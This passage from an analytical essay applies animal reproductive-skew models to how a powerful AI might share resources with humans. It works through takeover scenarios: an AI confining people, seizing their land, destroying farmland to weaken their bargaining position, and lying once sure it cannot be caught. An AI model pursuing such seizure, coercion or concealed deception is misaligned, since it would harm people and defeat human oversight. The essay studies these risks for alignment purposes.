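Human rulers face most of these costs, and they also need other people to do the repressing. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, as well as a large network of informers. The regime still fell after security forces did not open fire on about 70,000 people marching through Leipzig that October. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

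Persuasion can take less effort than force. Summers includes ideology among the sources of power he reviews, as when rulers use religious ritual to present the hierarchy as divine law. Rulers have less need to watch subjects who accept this, much as dominant monkeys have less need to fight subordinates that stop ovulating.

Rulers have also made concessions to keep the peace. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows earlier economists in arguing that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. In skew models' terms, voting rights and welfare payments were partly a peace incentive.

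Carvalho expects AI to weaken both reasons for making concessions, the threat of a strike and the threat of a revolt. If machines did the work, a strike would stop very little, and surveillance would make a revolt harder to organise. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. The researchers also found that China was exporting the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

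This is evidence that AI can make repression more effective, but it comes from governments that still had police officers to send. The methods in Carvalho's other examples would need fewer officers. A company that controlled an essential AI system could punish its opponents by cutting off their access. It could also make the system work badly for them in ways they might struggle to prove. Customised virtual worlds could keep people too absorbed to protest.

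Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility, with human elites as the despots. A human ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to shoot, but the machines might not obey either. An AI that ruled through copies of itself might not have that problem, unless the copies developed different goals.

### Would cheap control be harsher or gentler?

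The argument for expecting an AI to be harsher is that dominants have to compromise when control takes a lot of resources. Suppose an AI can keep 1.6 units by conceding 0.4 to humans who are free to leave. If it prevented them from leaving, it would have 1.8 units after their upkeep, minus whatever it takes to guard them. If guarding them takes 0.5 units, the AI is left with 1.3 and does better to make the concession. If guarding them takes 0.01, it is left with 1.79 and does better to hold them captive, even though its goals are the same.

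An experiment on meerkats gives this argument some support. In *Increased food availability raises eviction rate in a cooperative breeding mammal*, Dubuc, English and colleagues (2017) fed ten pregnant dominant females an extra egg a day. The fed females evicted more subordinates than other dominants did, even though they had less need to compete for food. They gained no more weight, which suggests that the extra energy went into the evictions. The researchers conclude that dominants may normally hold back because eviction takes energy they cannot spare. The effect may not be general, since in banded mongooses evictions seem to rise when food is scarce.

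The opposing argument is that rulers are often brutal because their control is weak. A government that cannot tell who is plotting may terrorise a whole town, when with better information it could arrest three people. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow also has less reason to punish people as a warning to others. Bell and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this argument, since dominant meerkats became more tolerant once their subordinates could not breed.

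The two meerkat experiments are compatible. Extra food made control easier to sustain while subordinates were still a threat, and dominants used more of it. Contraception removed the threat, and dominants relaxed their control. An AI might likewise become harsher while it was gaining resources and people could still hurt it, then milder once they could not.

But the dominant meerkats attacked less because the researchers had prevented every subordinate from breeding, which made the division of reproduction as unequal as it could be. If an AI could control people easily, they might likewise suffer less violence without gaining any resources or freedom. The AI would also lose little by punishing the wrong people, so it would have little reason to find out which of the 8 million people it had flagged were innocent.

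A dominant animal can also reduce resistance by leaving a share that nobody has to fight for. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, low-ranking animals evolved to give up contests more readily after a defeat when more of the group's reproduction was shared equally regardless of rank. An AI that guaranteed people a decent minimum might face less sabotage for the same reason. An AI that cared only about resources would have reason to keep this guarantee as long as it could lose more resources to sabotage than to the guarantee.

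## Would humans and an AI form a group at all?

An AI that guarantees people a decent minimum still deals with them, and it might prefer not to. Skew models allow for this, because each animal compares life in the group with life outside it, and the group breaks up if its members would do better apart.

### When is a partner worth keeping?

The condition for a lasting group, k ≥ a + x, can also be written k − a ≥ x, which means that a subordinate is worth keeping only if the surplus she adds is at least as large as her outside option.

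In the earlier example, the AI produces a = 100 alone and humans produce x = 0.4 without it. If humans add 0.5 to the AI's output, the AI has 100.1 after conceding 0.4, so it gains slightly by keeping them. If they add only 0.3, conceding 0.4 would leave it with 99.9, so it does better without them, even though they would still increase total output.

The models predict that the dominant will drive out a useless subordinate, or give her no reason to stay, rather than exploit her. She then gets x elsewhere. For humans, x would be 0.4, the same as they would get from a partnership under the concession model.

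Real animals follow this logic only loosely. Clutton-Brock (1998) pointed out that non-breeding subordinates can have little effect on a dominant's reproduction, and that breeding subordinates commonly reduce it. Yet subordinates breed in many species where they give dominants little direct help. One explanation is that dominants cannot stop them. Another is that eviction contests can do lasting harm, which Buston and colleagues note narrows the range of conditions in which an animal should start one.

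Clutton-Brock thought concessions were most likely among males that team up to win access to females. Such a male needs his partner, who can easily leave and may return with a rival team. Humans might be in a position similar to the partner's if several AIs competed and each valued human help, but if there were only one AI, people would have no rival to join.

A dominant can also need helpers and still want fewer of them. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, followed banded mongooses in Uganda for more than 12 years. They recorded older females driving out younger ones 31 times, about six at a time. The younger females were useful, since a litter was more likely to survive in the den when more females bred. But once the pups emerged, those born to dominant females survived less well if many other females had bred too.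 On average, breeding females did best when two to seven of them bred.

Dominants were more likely to evict females when the group had many potential breeders, and pregnant females were at greater risk. In 18 of the 31 cases, all the evicted females eventually returned. Of 32 females who were pregnant when evicted and later returned, 25 lost their litters before they returned.

The two-party model treats humanity as one subordinate, but an AI could be as selective as the mongooses. Suppose that 1% of people provide 90% of the surplus of 0.5, and that the outside option of 0.4 is spread evenly over everyone. That 1% would add 0.45 and need 0.004 to stay, while everyone else would add 0.05 and need 0.396. The other 99% would therefore fail the test for a partnership, even though humanity as a whole passes it.

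### Evicted to where?

When a subordinate bird leaves a territory, the dominant keeps all the food there. The dominant's a already includes that food, and the subordinate's x comes from a different place that the dominant does not use. The models treat both numbers as fixed by nature. But humans who stopped working with an AI would still be on the same planet, using farmland, water and electricity that it might want.

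Suppose the AI could produce 2 more units with the resources that humans live on. It would have 100 units after parting peacefully and 100.1 in a partnership with a surplus of 0.5. Seizing the resources would give it 102, minus whatever it lost in the process, so it would do better to seize them unless it lost more than 1.9 units. After a seizure, humans would have much less than 0.4, and perhaps nothing. If nobody could resist, humans would have to add 2.4 units instead of 0.4 before a partnership with free humans was worth as much to the AI as a seizure.

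An AI might also lower x to get better terms, even if it had no use for the land. With a surplus of 0.3 and an outside option of 0.4, no partnership is possible. If the AI destroyed enough farmland to cut x to 0.2, humans would rejoin the group for 0.2, half of what they could have had outside it before, and the AI would have 100.1. The AI has this motive only if it sets the terms. Under the restraint model, unrelated humans could take the whole surplus whatever x was, so the AI would gain nothing in the bargain by making them poorer.

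Human rulers have closed off outside options too. East Germany sealed the border in Berlin in 1961, after millions of its citizens, many of them skilled workers, had left for the West. The wall let the government keep useful people without matching what the West offered them. Summers discusses a 1970 theory by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who argued that geographic barriers to leaving helped create social classes, especially where there was war and conquest. An AI might be able to create such barriers wherever it needed them.

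Outside options could also shrink without anyone intending it, as they do for followers in Powers and Lehmann's model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people have less reason to train for a job, and firms have less reason to train them, once it looks likely to be automated. The skills may therefore begin to disappear before any machine can do the work. Humans would become less able to manage alone while still adding a large surplus.

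### Useful captives and unwanted neighbours

Whether a party is useful and whether it can leave are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Free to leave | Unable to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth keeping** | Gets at least x as a partner | Gets its upkeep, like a dairy cow |
| **Not worth keeping** | Gets x elsewhere | Gets whatever is left, like wildlife on land that farmers want |

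Skew models apply to parties that are free to leave, so they fit a dairy cow badly. A farmer gives her what keeps her producing milk, regardless of what she could find in the wild. Setting x, the payoff from leaving, to zero in the concession formula doesn't solve the problem, because an unrelated captive's share is then zero, and the farmer has to feed the cow to get milk.

The missing quantity is upkeep, which is what it would take to keep captive humans alive, working and under guard. Suppose a captive population would need 0.1 units to stay alive and working, and guarding it would take another 0.05. The AI would then keep the population captive for any surplus above 0.15. With a surplus of 0.3, free humans would leave the AI and have 0.4, while captives would stay and have 0.1.

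How captives live depends on what their keeper wants from them. A cat has an easier life than a battery hen because its owner wants company, and it may be better off than if it had to hunt for itself. The number of offspring, the unit used in skew models, would be a misleading measure of how well captives live. By that measure, chickens have done extremely well out of their association with people, because they are the most numerous birds on Earth.

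For captives who add nothing, both k − a and x are zero. The condition for a group becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is met, and the concession formula gives the captives a share of zero. In the equations, the AI is no better or worse off for having them, so the theory does not predict whether it would feed people, ignore them or clear them off the land. This may be the most important case for a very capable AI.

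### Would an AI leave people alone?

One optimistic argument is that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because this is how most species get along. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Divers swim around jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly anybody thinks about plankton. According to this argument, greater capability would not change the odds, because an AI that was better at destroying people would also be better at avoiding them or working with them.

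A count of peaceful relationships between species is a poor guide to the relationship between humans and AI, even though the examples are real. Many species coexist because they live in different places or want different things, and the count leaves out species that others have wiped out. The relevant cases are those in which the stronger species wanted what the weaker one lived on. The argument includes the concession that people have harmed rainforest animals without being hostile to them. A stronger species' indifference can therefore have effects ranging from leaving a weaker one in peace to destroying its home.

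The claim about capability is mistaken if the AI has something to gain. Suppose that driving people off their land would take 100 units of an AI's resources and bring it 5, while working around them would take 10. The AI works around them. If it becomes 100 times as efficient at both, driving people off takes 1 unit and still brings in 5, while working around them takes 0.1, so the AI takes the land. Its choice changes because both options take fewer resources while the land is worth as much as before. If the land were worth nothing to the AI, it would work around people in both cases.

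Whaling followed this pattern. Blue whales were mostly too fast for crews in sailing ships and rowing boats. Steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch them, and within about a century whalers had killed most of the world's blue whales, though people disliked whales no more than before.

Greater capability could also undermine cooperation by raising a, the amount the AI can produce alone. Bees are safe partly because no machine pollinates as cheaply. An AI that wanted rare orchids might hire people to pick them instead of building robots, but it would have less reason to as robots improved. It might also keep people in case they became useful later, although a few thousand might be enough for that.

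Grace (2023) answers the common objection that AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of tall buildings. By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. The obstacle is that people cannot tell ants what to do. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle.

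Even ants with no skills could make one useful bargain with people, which is to leave a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden and a promise that nobody would kill them. Humans whom an AI didn't need might likewise agree to get out of its way. But they would need somewhere to go, and the AI would save at most the resources it would otherwise use to remove them. Removing them would take fewer resources as the AI became more capable.

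Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. An AI might be able to win a war while still relying on people to mine copper and repair machines. That reliance would give people some protection for a time, though they might not know for how long.

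The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people devoted to serving ants. The ants give them nothing in return, and the two have no shared project. In one story, people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters but never study disease, and the colonies die of an infection nobody understands. In another, people find killing anteaters satisfying, so they farm the animals and release them next to the ants' nests. In a third, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics.

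These stories are about AI that people have managed to direct, so they are not evidence of what an indifferent AI would do. They do show how weak a party is when it contributes nothing and depends on another's devotion. A subordinate bird can leave if her share is too small, but ants cannot object to an anteater farm if they cannot grasp the idea of one. The kind of trade Grace describes may need only a few shared concepts, enough for "go over there", but people would need to understand much more to tell whether an AI was keeping a complicated promise.

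Conitzer thinks many researchers may have in mind a less extreme AI, whose plans people could understand with effort and help. People could then object to an anteater farm. Whether the AI had reason to listen would depend on its goals or its need for their cooperation.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The argument for peaceful coexistence concerns what an AI would choose to do about people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose nearly all their influence without any AI making such a choice. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and decide what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the need for people's labour, taxes and obedience matters even more.

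In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century roughly 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies pay workers, who spend the money on what they want. If machines did the work, most people would lose the wages that make them worth selling to. Governments also depend on people, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and citizens can stop cooperating with officials.

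The dominant party in this argument is a company or a state, which can produce more without people once it adopts AI. The human surplus then shrinks regardless of what the AI wants. Competition makes it hard for states to hold back from adopting AI, as it does for the firms in Hendrycks's argument. A state that relied on human soldiers and planners could fall behind its rivals.

The best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can be more independent of the public and can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. But oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Many states also support pensioners who no longer work. So institutions can keep serving people they no longer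 depend on.

But Norway's soldiers, judges and civil servants are still human, and its pensioners have votes and working relatives. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state where AI does most of the governing as well as most of the work, and no country has been in that position. Rentier states show that governments can become less responsive when they need people less, but not that voting would become meaningless if governments hardly needed people at all.

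Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would no longer finance the state and the state would gain economic power over them. The payments would give people money without making them more useful to the government or better able to live without it. People who owned land, power stations or shares in AI companies would be less dependent, but only while the state protected their property.

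Even without evictions or seizures, ordinary purchases could also reduce what people can do alone, since AIs might outbid them for land and energy. Firms might stop maintaining supply chains for things only humans need if other customers are more profitable.

AIs might also remove a limit on how much harm culture can do to people. A custom or ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them. If AIs could keep an ideology going among themselves, it could do people more harm and still survive.

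Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on earlier economic simulations, in which wages grow at first as automation spreads but collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore not prove that people were safe, because the human surplus could look largest not long before it disappeared.

They compare people at the end of this process to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison shows how powerless these people would be, but it makes them sound too secure. A farmer feeds cattle because they earn him more than their feed costs. People whose work nobody needed would be more like the deer that eat his crops, which use his resources and give him nothing in return.

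### How much does AI depend on people now?

AI still depends on people for almost everything, including running the power stations, making the chips and repairing the data centres. If people all stopped work, AI systems would not run for long, so *a* is close to zero and the human surplus is nearly the whole of joint output. It is much harder to tell how quickly this is changing.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of the whole economy that go to AI and to labour. These shares would show whether machines were taking over people's work, but not how much humans or AI could produce alone.

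The quantity k − a is what would be lost if people withdrew, which is not the same as their share of the work. If a safe has two locks and two people hold one key each, each person adds the entire contents, even if one does all the carrying. Similarly, AI could do 90% of a laboratory's research, and people would still add nearly all of its value if the work was useless without their supervision. People could also do most of the work but add very little, if more copies of the AI could replace them within a week.

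A better test would be to see how long a data centre could run without staff, then ask the same about the mines, chip factories and electricity grids it relies on.

Measuring x would require a different test, one that shows what people can still do without AI. In a carefully planned exercise, a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day to find out which services it could still provide. Practicing this regularly might also raise x.

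## What could take the place of relatedness?

Even a good measure of what people could do without AI would not determine the share they would accept. A subordinate's minimum share also depends on how much it values what the dominant gets. In animals, that value depends on relatedness, which is why close kin get less than strangers in the concession model.

Relatedness between sisters is the same in both directions. Neither sister can change it, and it stays the same however strong one of them becomes. Whatever replaced it between humans and an AI might have none of these properties.

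### Wasps that work for a stranger

Humans and an AI have no common ancestors, so the starting point is a relatedness of zero (r = 0). The closest case in nature is a nest of paper wasps, *Polistes dominulus*, taken over by a female of another species, *Polistes semenowi*. After a long and violent fight, she replaces the dominant female and lays her own eggs, which the remaining hosts raise. The hosts behave differently after a takeover, so they evidently detect some change.

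Green and colleagues used these takeovers as a natural experiment. In southern Spain they found 30 nests where a parasite was dominant and matched each with a nearby ordinary nest of similar size and with a similar number of adults. They removed ten eggs from each nest to stimulate laying, collected the nests a week later, and used genetic markers to work out who had laid the new eggs. The median relatedness between the dominant and her subordinates was 0.70 on ordinary nests and zero on nests with a dominant parasite.

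The concession model predicts that hosts should get a larger share of reproduction under a parasite than under a relative. They gain nothing through a stranger's offspring, so only young of their own could make staying worthwhile. With the birds' numbers, a subordinate would need 20% of the reproduction to stay at r = 0 and none at r = 0.7. But the wasp subordinates had a smaller share under a stranger. Parasites laid 96% of the eggs, while ordinary dominants laid 90%.

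The difference is statistically fragile, since its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.08 when the researchers left out one ordinary nest whose dominant had laid only 44% of the eggs. The figures cover only female offspring, because the researchers could not identify the mothers of more than half of the males on ordinary nests. But a concession model predicts a difference in the opposite direction, and there was no sign of one.

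Relative size changed along with kinship. The parasite was the largest wasp on 22 of 27 nests, whereas the ordinary dominant was the largest on 6 of 23. Green and colleagues explain the result by the parasite's greater strength, since a stronger dominant should win a larger share of reproduction in a tug-of-war. About three quarters of subordinates had at least one developed egg, but few had any offspring in the nest, which also suggests that they were competing for reproduction and losing. Because both factors changed, the comparison cannot show what a loss of kinship would do by itself. The parasite's extra strength could have outweighed a small concession to unrelated hosts.

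The hosts' options matter too. Parasites take over shortly before the first host offspring emerge, which is late in the season to start again. *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects* (Reeve and Keller, 2001) reports that in another paper wasp, a new nest with a single founder becomes less likely to survive, relative to an established group, as that time approaches. Green and colleagues did not measure how a host would have done alone. If her outside option was only 0.05 and joint output was 2, an unrelated host would have needed a share of just 2.5% to stay, less than the 4% that the hosts got. The model could then fit the parasites' nests, but not the ordinary ones, where close relatives should have needed nothing to stay but got 10%.

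Some fish fit the concession model better. *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew* (Josi, Heg and colleagues, 2021) compares cichlids from Lake Tanganyika that raise young in groups. In *Julidochromis ornatus*, group members are mostly unrelated, and helpers produce 41% to 56% of the young. Helpers in *Neolamprologus obscurus* are close kin, have underdeveloped gonads and apparently do not breed. A third species seems to combine high relatedness with a large share of young produced by helpers, and Josi and colleagues warn against treating the pattern as a general explanation.

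The wasps are a discouraging precedent for humans. A stronger outsider took over a working society when its members had few alternatives, and they kept working even though they gained almost nothing. But the parasite had no workers of her own and needed her hosts alive, and an AI might not depend on humans in that way.

### Two weights instead of one

Relatedness can be replaced with two *concern weights*. Let h be the value that humans place on a unit going to the AI, relative to a unit for themselves, and let c be the value that the AI places on a unit going to humans. If the AI is dominant, humans do at least as well by staying when

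pk + h(1 − p)k ≥ x + ha

Solving for p gives the smallest share that will keep them:

p = [x − h(k − a)] / [k(1 − h)]

This is the staying incentive with h in place of r. Human attachment to the AI lowers the incentive, and the AI's concern for humans does not appear in the formula.

That concern could still matter if it made the AI want to give more than the minimum. The AI's payoff, including what it values in the human share, is

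(1 − p)k + cpk = k[1 − (1 − c)p]

Suppose an AI values each unit of human payoff at c units of its own. When it hands over a unit, it loses 1 and gains c, so if c is below 1 it would concede no more than the minimum. This holds even for an AI that values human payoffs at 99% of its own. If c is above 1, it would give everything away.

If humans set the shares, as in the restraint model, the largest share they can take that the AI will tolerate is [k − a − cx] / [k(1 − c)], which depends on c but not h. The table uses the birds' numbers, with the AI as the dominant.

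| Humans' concern, h | AI's concern, c | Least humans accept | Most the AI tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |

The party that controls the division can exploit the other party's concern for it, but its own concern for the other party doesn't affect the division. An AI that set the terms would therefore gain by making people fond of it. If people came to resent it instead, and h fell to −0.25, they would demand 26%.

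Attachment has less effect when people add little. If the AI produces 100 alone and 100.5 with people, an h of 0.5 lowers the amount they need only from 0.4 to 0.3, because their help gives the AI little extra for them to value. A person who would miss the AI's company has a worse outside option, which also lowers the share they need, even if they do not care how the AI fares.

Mild concern for people would not stop the AI from seizing their resources either. In an earlier example, the AI could have 102 units by taking the resources that people live on, or 100.1 by working with them and leaving them 0.4. Working with them would leave it with 1.9 fewer units, so it would have to value each unit of theirs at 4.75 of its own to make up the difference.

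### When a little concern is enough

These results assume that payoffs are linear, so a unit is worth as much to somebody with plenty as to somebody with almost nothing. Suppose instead that the AI has diminishing returns and recognises that humans do too, with each payoff equal to the logarithm of what a party holds. If humans cannot credibly threaten to leave, the AI chooses the p that maximises

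ln[(1 − p)k] + c ln(pk)

A slightly larger p loses the AI 1/(1 − p) and gains it c/p. The two are equal when

p = c / (1 + c)

With c = 0.01, humans get about 1% of joint output, however large it is. At an output of 2, they would get 0.02, far less than their outside option of 0.4, so a threat to leave would protect them better if they had one. At an output of 100.5 they would get almost 1, and at 10,000 they would get 99. Under the plain concession model they would get 0.4 in every case. Slight concern can therefore give people more than the ability to leave does, if the AI is productive enough.

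Even a seizure would not leave the humans destitute. An AI with 102 units and a concern weight of 0.01 would hand back about 1 unit, because it would value the first unit it gave back more than the last unit it kept.

This depends on the AI's own payoff having diminishing returns. If that payoff were linear and only the value it placed on human welfare were logarithmic, the AI would maximise (1 − p)k + c ln(pk). The solution is pk = c, so humans would get 0.01 units however much there was to divide. An AI that could always use more resources, for example to run ever larger calculations, would be closer to the linear case.

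The result also treats humanity as one party, but how the AI's concern adds up across people could matter more than how strong it is. If the AI gave each person a separate weight of 0.01, 100 people would together get half of everything, and 8 billion would get nearly all of it.

### Mothers, daughters and maternal instincts

Some pairs of animals have unequal weights. Reeve and Keller (1995), in *Partitioning of reproduction in mother-daughter versus sibling associations*, worked out what happens when a daughter helps her mother. Each animal's weight, which Reeve and colleagues call effective relatedness, is its relatedness to the other's offspring divided by its relatedness to its own. The daughter's weight is 1 if her mother keeps the same mate, because full siblings are as closely related to her as her own young. The mother's weight is 0.5, because her grandchildren are half as closely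 related to her as her own young.

When h is 1, the first inequality in the previous derivation no longer contains p and becomes k ≥ a + x. A daughter who gains from the group at all will stay even without a share of the breeding. This prediction motivated the comparisons of ants, wasps, birds and mammals in which mothers mostly monopolised breeding. The evidence does not favour the concession model over the tug-of-war model, which also predicts that such a daughter will not compete. In many families, moreover, a daughter does not breed because the only male available is her father.

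The daughter's weight falls to 0.5 if her mother takes a new mate, because the next young are only half-siblings. With an outside option of 0.8 and the birds' other numbers unchanged, she would then need a 30% share of reproduction to stay, whereas before she needed none.

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI maternal instincts. He argued that a mother with her baby was the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. In this report's notation, he wants c to be large and to stay large after AI becomes far more capable than people.

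A mother's care for her baby is good evidence that strong concern can survive an enormous difference in power. Most mothers look after their babies even though a baby cannot threaten to leave or fight. But natural selection favored this concern because mothers pass on their genes through their children. People would not be an AI's offspring in that sense, so developers would have to create the concern themselves, and the proposal does not explain how.

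The skew models also suggest a difficulty, because an animal mother who feeds her infant daughter may still monopolise breeding once the daughter is grown. Her care for a dependent baby does not extend to sharing what she wants for herself with an adult. Humans would depend on the AI as a baby does on its mother, but they would have plans of their own, as an adult daughter does. A baby also has limited control over its mother, since crying may bring food but the mother decides where they live. People with a motherly AI might likewise be safe and well fed but have little say in how the world was run.

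### Interdependence without kinship

Unrelated animals can also have an interest in each other's welfare. If A's ordinary behaviour benefits B, B does better while A is alive and well, so B has a reason to help A even if A never returns the favour. Biologists call this a *stake*, or *fitness interdependence*. *Cooperating to show that you care* notes that researchers have discovered the principle several times, under names such as pseudo-reciprocity and vested interests.

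*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) gives mates, people who pool their risks, and brothers-in-arms as examples of fitness interdependence. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* (Dyble, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to relatives by marriage, who can have an interest in the same future children even though they may share no recent ancestor. The paper derives a coefficient of shared reproductive interest that takes the place of relatedness.

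In 2005, the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed a general measure called the stake, s. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* explains it with the example of a person who gives someone else a benefit b and gets back sb because the two depend on each other. The helper gains overall if sb is greater than what they give up by helping. *Principles of cooperation across systems* points out that Hamilton's rule does not strictly require common descent and can hold even between cooperators of different species. Unlike relatedness between sisters, a stake can be greater than 1 or less than zero.

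A stake above 1 would greatly change the concession model. Suppose an AI already gives people the 0.4 units that keep them from leaving. If it put another 0.1 into their health and they then produced 0.15 more, it would gain 0.05. It would keep giving until an extra unit for people returned only one unit to it. This would raise the human share without any sympathy on the AI's part, much as a farmer gains by feeding a working horse well.

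But this kind of stake disappears when the AI stops needing human work. A soldier's stake in his comrade may likewise end with the war, whereas kinship lasts even after a relative can no longer help. A stake is therefore a poor substitute for kinship in the case that worries people most, since it doesn't protect people whose work adds nothing. Developers could try to make the dependence last longer, for example by designing critical equipment that only people could operate, but this would give an AI that could redesign the equipment a reason to do so.

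People could also misjudge the relationship. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* notes that people can't know for certain how far their interests depend on another's. They rely on cues such as a feeling of closeness. A friendly AI could supply those cues whether or not it needed anyone, which would raise h and leave c unchanged.

### Copying sympathy and pride

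Byrnes wants to build concern directly. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from a scenario in which a research group already has a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats with no regard for people. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to stop development have failed. Byrnes asks what the group should write in the AGI's reward function.

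Byrnes considers two human drives, compassion for friends and the wish to be liked and admired, which he now calls *Sympathy Reward* and *Approval Reward*. Humans also have reversed versions of both, which make it pleasant to see enemies suffer and to provoke them. He thinks AI designers can and should leave the reversed versions out.

Sympathy Reward is close to a concern weight, but it depends on how people feel rather than on what they own or are free to do. Byrnes expects that an AGI with this drive alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that felt more pleasure. A high c therefore doesn't protect people if it is attached to the wrong thing.

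Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people it leads to pride, respect for others' wishes and a habit of following social norms. Byrnes reasons that sympathy would overwhelm these motives if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak, so some strength in between should give a useful mixture, though he admits he does not know what that strength is.

Byrnes is also unsure whether pride and norms would survive in an AGI that nobody could challenge, and he argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts with the theory that people generally act to gain prestige, and argues that an AGI that wanted admiration in this way could brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist also points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI clever enough to be certain that nobody would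 catch it would lack this deterrent. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to somebody who cannot reward or punish them, such as a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character, so this motive does not lead people to seek control. The pessimist replies that such pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, and that people with unchecked power over others tend to go wrong. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed sane and fairly humble. If people do need that contact, designers might be able to find the mechanism and change it.

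The optimist then returns to the example of lying. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he is right, although it annoys them. He fears failing to be honest and correct, qualities he takes pride in, more than he fears other people's anger. This difference matters because an AGI that merely feared being caught would wait for a plan that could not fail.

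Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. In his example, a man becomes proud of knowing about wine either because people he admires love it, or because he loved it first and came to admire others who did. The first route is risky in an AGI because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, and both win approval. Byrnes prefers the second route, by which an AGI that innately disliked confusion might come to admire clear thinkers and then take pride in telling people the truth.

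The optimist's distinction between pride and fear is convincing, but the evidence that it would hold for a mind without equals is weak. Byrnes examines the motives of somebody who has always lived among equals, and Lee Kuan Yew did not have absolute power. The emperors whom Summers describes support the pessimist, though people who fight their way to a throne may already be unusually ruthless. Nobody has observed a mind with human-like pride and no equals. Relatedness avoids the problem because a sister's r does not fall when she becomes stronger. A concern weight that came from wanting approval might fall as soon as the AI could get approval by force.

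### Whom would the AI care about?

A drive to care also needs a target. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and soft touch. Learning extends the reaction to people who are absent. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes these detectors as rough heuristics that can miss people or respond to things that aren't people.

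An AGI with similar detectors might not count humans as worth caring about, just as most people don't count bacteria. Or it might care about teddy bears and spend resources on them that people could have used. With logarithmic payoffs, an AI that valued humanity as much as itself and cared about nobody else would leave humans half of all resources. If it also gave the same weight to 99 other groups, humans would get 1/101, or about 1%. They would get the same share if the AI cared only about itself and humanity but gave humanity a weight of 0.01.

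The boundary around who receives empathy can also move. Some people regard bees as little machines until a friend or an essay persuades them otherwise. Byrnes points out that people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathise with somebody, and that they choose partly by what feels better. An AGI whose plans harmed people would find it unpleasant to keep thinking about their suffering. It might learn to stop seeing them as able to suffer, and then continue with its plans.

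Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine learning to recognise human faces and speech, and tuning the AGI to care about people specifically. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to. This is more practical than waiting for the right circle of concern to emerge, but a face detector cannot settle whether a simulated person counts, or somebody who has replaced much of their brain with electronics.

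Concern can also turn into spite. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit produces compassion for friends and spite towards enemies. In the concession model, a negative c would not change humans' share, since they would have x whether they stayed or left. But a spiteful AI would spend resources to reduce x. At c = −0.5, it would give up as much as 0.2 units to deprive people of 0.4, even if it had no use for what they lost.

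### Copies of one AI

The closest thing to kinship in the AI case may be the relationship between copies of the same system. If a thousand copies all want the same outcome in the world, such as a proof of one theorem, each values resources held by another copy as much as its own, which amounts to giving the others a weight of 1. The copies would need no staying incentives or peace incentives among themselves, and asking how unequally they divided resources would make no sense.

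Whether two copies of an AI share interests depends on whether their goals refer to the same result, and common code does not guarantee that. Two copies that each want money in their own account run identical programs but have conflicting interests, so each gives zero weight to the other's interests. Copies that start with a common goal could also develop different goals if they went on learning from different work.

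Reeve and Keller's 2001 review extends the concession model to large insect colonies by treating the workers as a collective dominant. Thousands of workers with similar genetic interests might control a queen, though no single worker could. Copies of an AI might likewise be dominant as a group even if no copy was dominant alone.

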